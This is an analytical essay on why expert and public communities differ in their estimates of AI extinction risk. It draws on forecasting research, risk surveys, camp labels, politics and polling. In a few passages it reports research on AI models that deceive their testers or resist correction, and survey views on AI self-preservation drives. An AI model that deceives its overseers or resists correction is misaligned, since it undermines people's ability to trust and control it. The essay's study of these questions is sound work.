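A referee may never find out whether he judged a paper well, but events can show that a forecaster was wrong. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in a piece with the same title, explains that Tetlock asked the experts to rate three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

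Many predictions failed, and the experts had explanations ready. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, lists seven:

- The test of the prediction was flawed.
- An improbable outside shock intervened.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- Only the timing was off.
- The future is hopelessly unpredictable.
- It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
- It was just bad luck.

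Any of these defences can be true. A government can, for example, survive by only two votes. The defences look self-serving because experts used the "almost happened" one for their own mistakes but rejected it when their rivals used it. Both camps on AI could do the same. Someone who expected dangerous AI by a certain year could say that only the timing was off, or that too much caution was the right mistake to make, and someone who expected no serious accidents could call the first one a fluke.

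Tetlock also checked whether the experts changed their minds as much as Bayes' rule says they should. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if their view was wrong. Few considered that they might be wrong unless prompted, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. From the two answers, Tetlock could calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known.

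How far the experts updated their beliefs depended on how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain most things by one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who draw on many ideas and criticise their own "foxes". After a failed prediction, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and foxes by 59%. After a successful one, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

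This difference adds up over time. Suppose a hedgehog and a fox each start out 60% confident in a theory, and the rule requires them to lose 20 points after a failure and gain 20 after a success. After one of each, the fox is back at about 60%, but the hedgehog has reached 72%, even though the theory failed as often as it succeeded. Different starting beliefs cannot justify this, because the standard came from the experts' own answers. General slowness to change one's mind does not explain it either, since hedgehogs would then have raised their confidence too little after successes. But Tetlock's figures do not show whether hedgehogs were protecting their standing with a group, their personal reputation or simply a favourite theory.

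LeCompte reports that experts' forecasts were about as accurate as those of well-informed non-specialists, and that experts overestimated the chance of rare events more than the non-specialists did.

### Whose training covers extinction?

If professional judgment protects people only on tasks they have practised, it matters whether anyone has practised estimating the chance of extinction from AI. Margolis's account suggests looking for people who have seen many similar cases and learned how they turned out.

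A machine-learning researcher spends years trying ideas and often learns fairly soon whether they worked. She can probably tell when a story about runaway AI assumes something that training methods do not produce. But the story also depends on how governments, companies and armies would behave, and on systems more capable than any she has built. On these parts of the question, she may be no better placed than a judge asked about climate change. Most of the AI experts in Field's survey had not heard of the argument from instrumental convergence.

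Safety researchers know that argument well. They also run experiments on whether models deceive people or resist correction, and the results can surprise them. They are more likely than anyone else to have trained judgement about how people might lose control of AI. However, their stake in the danger being real makes them uncomfortably similar to Koehler's parapsychologists, and machine-learning researchers whose colleagues dismiss the danger resemble his sceptics.

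Skilled forecasters practise turning untidy evidence into probabilities, and tournaments score them on it. Tetlock found that people who forecast well over short periods also did well over long ones and outside their specialism, which is good reason to think their skill might carry over to AI. But they mostly practise on events that resolve within a few years. Foxes did better than hedgehogs partly because they predicted less change, a habit that works well except when something unprecedented happens. Scoring is also a weak test of very small probabilities. It would take a hundred or more comparable questions to tell a forecaster who is right to say 0.1% from one who should have said 2%.

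In the judges study, professionals sometimes disagreed, but their disagreements did not correlate with their worldviews. Estimates of AI risk do correlate with the community people belong to. This suggests that no shared professional judgment covers the whole question, although each group may judge its own part well.

None of the three groups gets feedback on extinction. Humanity's survival so far fits an estimate of 20% by 2100 almost as well as one of 0.1%, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Tetlock's *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007) describes a similar problem among American political advisers in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Reagan was dangerous, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. When events went against them, both sides rationalised their mistakes. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning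 structure", in which what happens doesn't correct people's beliefs.

Researchers can answer smaller questions, such as whether a particular training method makes a model deceptive. Enough of these answers could improve a specialist's judgment, as practice improves a lawyer's. But to estimate the probability of extinction, she would have to combine many such answers with guesses about politics and future technology, and nobody has had the chance to practise that and find out how accurate they were.

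## What different communities estimate

Researchers have collected several thousand estimates of the risk of extinction, though nobody has had the practice that would make such an estimate trustworthy. The estimates give some idea of how well a person's community predicts the estimate they give, but they are hard to compare because the surveys asked different people about different events.

### The 2026 expert panel

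The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel, known as LEAP, about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that there had been little systematic work on the full range of expert and public views. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel answered its ninth set of questions, including how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

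The 277 experts who answered the panel's second set of questions, in August and September 2025, were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The respondents also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. If the mix of experts was similar in 2026, fewer than half worked in computer science or industry, so the median expert's view may differ from the median AI researcher's. The institute's 2026 highlights give one catastrophe figure for all the experts together, so they don't show whether, for example, economists and computer scientists gave very different estimates.

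The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely people thought it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

Superforecasters' place at the top of this list is surprising, because their estimates of catastrophic risk in the institute's 2022 tournament seemed much lower than the experts'. That difference became a main topic of *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 80,000 Hours' interview with the institute's research director. Superforecasters' doubts about an AI apocalypse don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The panel's written reasons suggest that people disagree about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into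 protective rules long before a tenth of humanity had died. Some panelists expected this, and others were less confident.

The panel also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under two scenarios for 2030. The experts' median was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. How fast people expect AI to improve therefore considerably affects how dangerous they think it is.

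### AI researchers

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is weaker evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is than it seems. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may well consider that far too much risk to accept for faster progress. Someone who puts it at 20% may still oppose a slowdown because they expect a more reckless country to take the lead. Wanting to slow down also no longer marks someone as a member of a small community. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans polled held that view, and that the worry crossed party lines.

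People inside the companies also differ in their views. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, which is a milder request than a slowdown, and the petition leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Still, being paid by an AI company does not necessarily make people deny that AI is dangerous.

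The survey by Field, published in February 2025, allows a closer look at differences between kinds of AI expert. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average answers to four of them:

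| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers throughout. Safety researchers differed from both, but the size of the gap varied widely between questions. On whether people overstate the risks, they scored 1.7 points below academics, about 1.4 times the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the whole sample's answers varied). On whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, the gap was only a third of a standard deviation. The groups were therefore fairly close on one of the main premises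 of the argument for danger but far apart on its conclusion. They also disagreed sharply about the off switch, and someone who trusts it can accept that AI will develop such a drive without being very alarmed.

All of these results depend on very few safety researchers. Each of their nine averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which Field belonged to.

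In Field's two clusters, people who saw AI as a tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, they could switch it off, and others exaggerated the risks. Those who saw it as an agent expected it to have drives for self-preservation and gave more weight to safety. But the clusters are correlations among answers, and many people fell between them. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% accepted the first statement and 77% the second. These views are compatible, because a person can think a risk gets too much attention and still want the people who build the technology to attend to it.

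Field also found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, though the paper's figures for familiarity are inconsistent. The abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but a table reports that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which means at least 37% had heard of it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning.

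The older figure that people still quote comes from an autumn 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but about half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

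Critics suspected that the survey had attracted worried people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined because many of the questions seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to such criticism by noting that the survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways. Three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't address the concern that less worried researchers were less likely to take part.

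About six in seven invited researchers did not take part. If all of them would have given an estimate below 5%, only 7% of those invited would be at 5% or above, compared with half of those who responded. That assumption is unrealistic, because most people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to the subject. But Dietterich's refusal shows that the bias occurred in at least one case, and nobody knows how many others felt as he did.

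### People who work on AI safety

The people most involved in reducing the risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The organisers didn't mention AI in the question, so the figures also include nuclear war, engineered diseases and any other cause.

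Even within the field, people disputed whom these attendees represented. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by leading advocates of those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted that the attendees leaned towards one school of thought but doubted that the essays had swayed them much, since many had probably answered the poll before reading the essays. Others noted that people who want to halt AI development, and people around Yudkowsky's institute, have their own leaders, whose estimates might be higher.

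Younger people near the AI safety field seem to share its outlook. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who were mostly junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. At most half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 10% or higher.

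The leaders' 25% estimate is a poor guide to what ordinary effective altruists and rationalists believe, because both movements include many people who do not work on AI. Effective altruists have also ranked several other causes above AI.

Answers may also depend on who is asking. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an older poll of people working on long-term AI risk, run by someone employed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its results differed from those of other polls, and its author guessed that this was due to a combination of chance, people tending to give lower estimates when they speak publicly under their own names, and respondents knowing who had written to them. If the guess about public estimates is right, even people who work on AI risk feel some pressure to sound moderate.

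### How much depends on the question

The main estimates look like this side by side:

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 worried participants in the 2023 study | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptical participants in the same study | May 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5%, or 10% in one wording |
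| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |

Each survey in the table used a different question. AI researchers and panel experts both estimated 5%, but this is partly a coincidence because their questions covered different outcomes. Only the researchers' question covered AI systems taking power from humans without killing anyone, and only the panel's covered a war caused by AI that killed a fifth of humanity but from which the rest recovered.

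The 2023 study defined existential catastrophe especially narrowly. Short of extinction, an event counted only if the world economy shrank to less than $1 trillion a year, or the population to less than a million people, and stayed there for at least a million years. The organisers had cleared this definition with some of the worried participants. But one reader who expects AI to take over thought it covered only about a quarter of existential catastrophes from AI, because they saw no reason for a takeover to destroy the economy or kill almost everyone. On that view, a person who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40% would have to answer 10%, so some of the worried participants' estimates may considerably understate their concern.

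Experts give higher estimates when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of them. The LEAP experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but their question required more than 800 million deaths. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an outcome could qualify as catastrophic in the MIT study with a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage to democracy. Within LEAP, the experts' median for 2050 falls from 62% for the small disaster to 2% for the large one.

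The deadline also affects estimates, though less than severity does. The same LEAP experts more than doubled their estimate when the deadline moved from 2050 to 2100. The panel's scenarios of AI progress raised another difficulty. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, noticed that an early report gave each scenario a probability without explaining that this meant the chance that it would match reality best. The institute agreed to correct this. The reader then asked whether the numbers were probabilities at all, since the question had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

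The picture also changes when a survey doesn't ask for probabilities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threats were not their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance when asked about it and still write about disinformation or job losses when the question is open. It is debatable which answer reveals their real view, but sceptics will naturally quote the UCL survey, while people worried about extinction will quote the AI Impacts one.

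### Gaps between groups and spread within them

Part of the gap between communities remains after accounting for question wording. The summit attendees' median of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the AI researchers' 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so the attendees' odds were about six times as high. Because the summit question covered every cause, a fairer comparison may be with the LEAP experts' median of 10% for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. That is odds of 1 to 9, which makes the attendees' odds three times as high.

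Summit attendees disagreed at least as much among themselves. The middle half gave answers between 14% and 50%. The odds at the top of that range are about six times those at the bottom, which is about as large as the gap between the median attendee and the median AI researcher. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. At least 38% of AI researchers gave an answer of 10% or more in 2023, so a good many of their answers would have fit in with those at the summit.

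In the 2023 study, by contrast, the worried group's final odds were about 200 times those of the sceptics. No survey of an ordinary profession has found a gap close to this size. The organisers had picked people for their disagreement, so the gap should not be treated as typical of differences between communities. Individuals can be that far apart, though. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 ranging from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

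Community membership predicts estimates of AI risk well when the members work on that risk or were selected for their views. In Field's survey, whether respondents were academics or industry staff predicted very little about their estimates. Knowing that someone works on AI safety is a fair reason to expect an estimate above 10%, but that estimate could be 14% or 50%.

Forecasters can disagree even when they have no careers to protect. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading language models for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, as defined for the panel. Their forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of about five in odds. Human influence still affects the models, since they learned from human writing and from training by their developers, but a spread of this size can arise without any forecaster worrying about their friends' opinions.

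### Reasons for caution about the correlation

Part of the link between group and estimate exists almost by definition, because people choose their field partly based on what they already believe. People rarely spend their careers preventing a disaster they consider impossible, so a survey of AI safety staff will find worried people, just as a survey of vegetarians will find people who care about animals.

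Communities also differ in when they expect powerful AI. The median summit attendee expected an even chance of artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all jobs, by 2033, while the LEAP experts' median date for AI that most of the panel would accept as general was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Someone who expects powerful AI sooner has more years before 2100 in which it could go wrong, which probably explains some of the gap in risk estimates but not most of it. Even when the LEAP experts assumed rapid progress, their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose only to 10%. Among the summit attendees, expected date and estimated risk were only weakly correlated (−0.25), so differences in timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

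Field's result about familiarity also has several possible explanations. Learning the arguments for danger may make people worry. This is roughly Field's interpretation, since the paper recommends explaining the basic concepts better. But people who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety, and people with friends in the field may pick up the vocabulary and the worry together. A survey that questions everyone once cannot separate these explanations. To do that, someone would have to teach the concepts to randomly chosen researchers, or follow the same people for years and see whether the reading or the worry came first.

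## How a view on AI risk becomes a sign of group membership

In Kahan's account, identity can bias a belief only once the belief stands for a group. Identity could therefore help explain the stalled debate over AI only if people can tell someone's camp from their estimate of the risk, and care which camp it is. Specialists and people in Washington often do both. American voters started to only recently, and to a limited extent.

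### The names the camps use

Before the dispute about AI, internet users first applied the word "doomer" to people who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. No single person seems to have coined the AI sense. By 2023, technologists who wanted AI to advance quickly were using it for almost anyone who took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. The term has since become so ordinary that *Why They Disagree*, an academic study, introduces the dispute as one between "boomers" and "doomers".

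"Accelerationist" started as an academic criticism. The theorist Benjamin Noys used it around 2010 for thinkers who hoped to get past capitalism by speeding it up. In 2022 some pseudonymous writers on Twitter proudly adopted the word and called their movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a parody of effective altruism's name. The best known of them was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos". The movement's supporters think technological progress should go faster and that attempts to restrain AI are more dangerous than AI. Supporters added "e/acc" to their names on social media and some opponents added a pause symbol, so readers could see which side a person was on before reading their arguments.

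Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, a utopian picture of the future and roots in eugenics, and they blame the movements for the race to build human-level AI. They apply the label both to accelerationists and to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction, and neither group likes being classed with the other.

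All these labels classify people by their conclusions or associates and leave out their reasons. A machine-learning professor who has never met an effective altruist might read about models that deceive their testers and settle on a 10% chance of catastrophe. An accelerationist would still call her a doomer, and she might hesitate to mention the figure to a colleague who studies bias in sentencing software. But the labels come from a fairly small group of people who argue online, and many researchers probably don't follow the argument closely enough to care what either side would call them.

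### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to writing on extinction by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of science. These backgrounds lead people to describe the same failure differently. If a hiring program keeps rejecting women, a safety researcher may see a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher may see a company automating long-standing discrimination.

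Each field also has a standing complaint about the other. The ethics field complains that talk of extinction draws resources away from present harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". Critics of AI ethics make the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to build into a model.

The distraction argument does more to turn a factual belief into a sign of allegiance. It is about the effects of talking about extinction, so it could be correct even if the danger were real. But an ethics researcher who accepts it has a reason to dislike a high estimate of the risk before she looks at any evidence, because agreeing would help a rival for funding and seem to let down the people she is trying to protect. Safety researchers have less reason to deny that present harms exist, since admitting them doesn't weaken their theory.

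The 2023 letter calling for a pause did not bring the fields together, even though many ethics researchers also wanted the industry to slow down and the letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues. Within days the four published a reply that accused the letter of hype and fearmongering, and of ignoring harms that companies were already causing. Roytburg and Miller count support for the pause as common ground between the fields, which seems to overstate their agreement.

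Few people are well placed to bring the two fields together. In Roytburg and Miller's network of conference papers, 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83% to 91%. A typical researcher in either field therefore has few colleagues in the other whose respect she could gain or lose.

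### Washington

Effective altruists had a reputation problem in Washington. Their most prominent political donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave tens of millions of dollars to campaigns before his exchange collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In 2023 journalists reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics saw a rich network steering lawmakers towards remote dangers, while defenders replied that Congress needed people who understood the technology. Either way, an aide who brought up extinction now risked looking like a representative of that network.

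Trump administration officials became openly hostile to concern about AI risk in 2025. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The government later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it. He was responding to an essay in which one of the company's founders described his own fear of the technology. Anthropic may well have commercial motives, but Sacks treated a belief about AI as a tactic, and anyone who wanted good relations with the administration could see that concern about AI risk was unwelcome.

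Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored a state bill on AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors stricter regulation. Both groups back candidates from both parties, so a politician's position on AI may reveal more about their donors than about their party. According to TechYes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026), candidates had not clearly set themselves apart on AI because the issue was so new.

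These coalitions are not very stable. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. This put Altman at odds, at least in tone, with a campaign group that OpenAI's president had helped to fund.

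### American voters

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). Ideology made little difference then. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026.

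Other polls also find more worry on the left, but the gap depends on the question. Landymore describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in September 2026. The table also includes figures from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and from its survey on technology in general, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

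| Poll | View | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| YouGov, 2026 | The same | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| Politico, in Landymore | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
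| Politico, in Landymore | Development should pause | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| YouGov, technology survey | Concerned that some technology will end humanity | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |

Partisans differ most on how serious the risks of AI are, and much less on the chance that AI destroys humanity. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that it could were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. These comparisons are rough, because "AI risks" also includes harms such as job losses, and liberals and Democrats are not the same group. But the pattern resembles the result of the Zika experiment, in which political associations changed how people felt about the virus. Partisans may be learning how to feel about AI faster than they are changing their predictions about it.

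Only liberals moved. One possible reason is that Republicans took power. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures American opinion daily, found that in December 2024, a month after winning the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans began to support AI development more than Democrats did. Its author suggests that partisans may support powerful technologies more when their own party governs. Liberals may instead have found three years of news about AI alarming, but that wouldn't explain why conservatives, who lived through the same three years, did not. Political loyalties could have distorted either group's judgment, and the averages can't show which.

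Many of these opinions are lightly held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of an early YouGov poll, warned that people who know nothing about a subject give pollsters answers that will not affect how they vote. A belief held this lightly is a poor test of loyalty, since people's friends are unlikely to ask about it.

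Partisan differences over other worries about AI are small or recent. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no clear partisan difference in fear of losing jobs to AI until early 2026, when a gap of about four points appeared.

### How an issue acquires a party

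Jacobson and her colleagues studied an earlier stage of this process by surveying 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of these legislators, 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The share was only six points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. The parties disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation.

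They also studied four AI bills that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and identified four things that can set off a partisan fight: how politicians define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing area of policy they attach it to. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first warned that the software might be racially biased. When this met resistance, they argued for transparency instead, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. A 2021 Colorado bill on insurance pricing centred on racial discrimination, set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on party lines. A year later, some vocal opponents of that bill backed restrictions on facial recognition after six academics spoke or wrote in favour.

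The question of extinction is less likely to divide the parties, because neither has a long-standing position on it. But the obvious remedy is regulation, which already divides them, and the most prominent speakers on AI now include technology billionaires and a White House that has mocked AI safety. The YouGov split is roughly what one would expect from the work of Jacobson and her colleagues. Their evidence concerns policy, though, and only about 2% of the legislators they contacted replied. A Republican can also judge the danger accurately and still vote against regulation because he dislikes regulation.

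Political campaigning may not always divide people. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Fear of extinction might affect people differently from fear of unemployment, but the result is a reason to doubt that AI will inevitably become as divisive as climate change.

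### Worldviews and arguments

If AI divided Americans along the same cultural lines as gun control, Kahan's worldview scales should predict their attitudes toward it. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues adapted his measures of individualism and egalitarianism for a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults. Both measures helped predict attitudes toward the use and governance of AI. Individualists were more positive about AI, according to a summary in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

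The survey had no question about extinction, and its scales do not explain well why specialists differ from the public. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI, most of whom had worked in technical fields. Among the public, less individualistic people tended to be warier of AI. The students were less individualistic than the public, yet they supported the use of AI much more.

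*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, analyzes what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The researchers used language models to separate the guests' arguments into premises, then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists disagreed. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes and effects, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Values accounted for about a third of disagreements about AI companions, though that sample was small.

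Koçak and her co-authors say that explanations based on worldviews and moral values would not predict this pattern. This is a weak objection to Kahan's theory, which is about people with different loyalties disagreeing over facts. Americans who argue about climate change, for example, mostly agree that floods are bad. Forecasts about AI are also hard to check, so bias would have more room there than almost anywhere else. Stronger evidence against an identity explanation is that the speakers seldom disputed current facts. Such disputes made up only 19% of the underlying disagreements, about half the share expected from the number of factual premises. Hierarchical individualists in Kahan's experiments doubted a scientist's expertise when his conclusion conflicted with their views, and the podcast guests showed less of this resistance. Still, the study covers what people said in public, which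 may differ from how they reached their views, and Koçak and her co-authors warn that the dispute could still become one about identity.

### Divisions inside the parties

Both parties contain people who worry about AI and people who don't. Among Republicans, Bannon's populists are fighting Sacks and his allies in the technology industry. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) argues that Trump's order on AI served economic elites at the expense of consumer protections that populists want. In 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government test advanced AI for catastrophic risks. Democrats in California disagreed in 2024 over a bill on catastrophic harm from AI, which the state senator Scott Wiener wrote, Nancy Pelosi opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

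This makes it harder for voters to learn a party line. Saunders argues in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* that liberals and conservatives sorted themselves into the two parties from the 1970s, after party leaders had made their differences clear enough for voters to act on. Leaders have not done this for AI, and on some questions they would struggle to find a disagreement to exploit. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Republicans are more than a quarter of American adults, so most of them would not be opposed even if every opponent were a Republican.

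## How groups come to agree without motivated reasoning

Members of a group can hold similar views about AI even when each weighs the evidence fairly. They may join because they already agree, learn from the same sources after joining, or follow colleagues whose judgment has proved good.

### Who joins and who leaves

Imagine 10,000 people who have each thought about AI on their own. Someone then founds a society to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and everyone who puts that risk above 20% joins.

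| Estimate | People | Join? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | No |
| 5% | 3,000 | No |
| 10% | 2,000 | No |
| 30% | 800 | Yes |
| 60% | 200 | Yes |

The average estimate is 7.5% among all 10,000 people, 36% among the 1,000 members, and 4.3% among the 9,000 outsiders. A survey taken the next day would show that the members' average estimate was about eight times the outsiders', though nobody had changed their mind.

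Departures can widen the gap even when the only people who change their minds become less worried. Suppose 100 of the members at 30% read some good counterarguments, lower their estimates to 10% and leave. The average among the society's remaining 900 members rises to 36.7%.

Real communities sort people more gradually. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell's account of this. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find them weak stop listening. The others hear a second round, and so on. How strong an argument seems to someone depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

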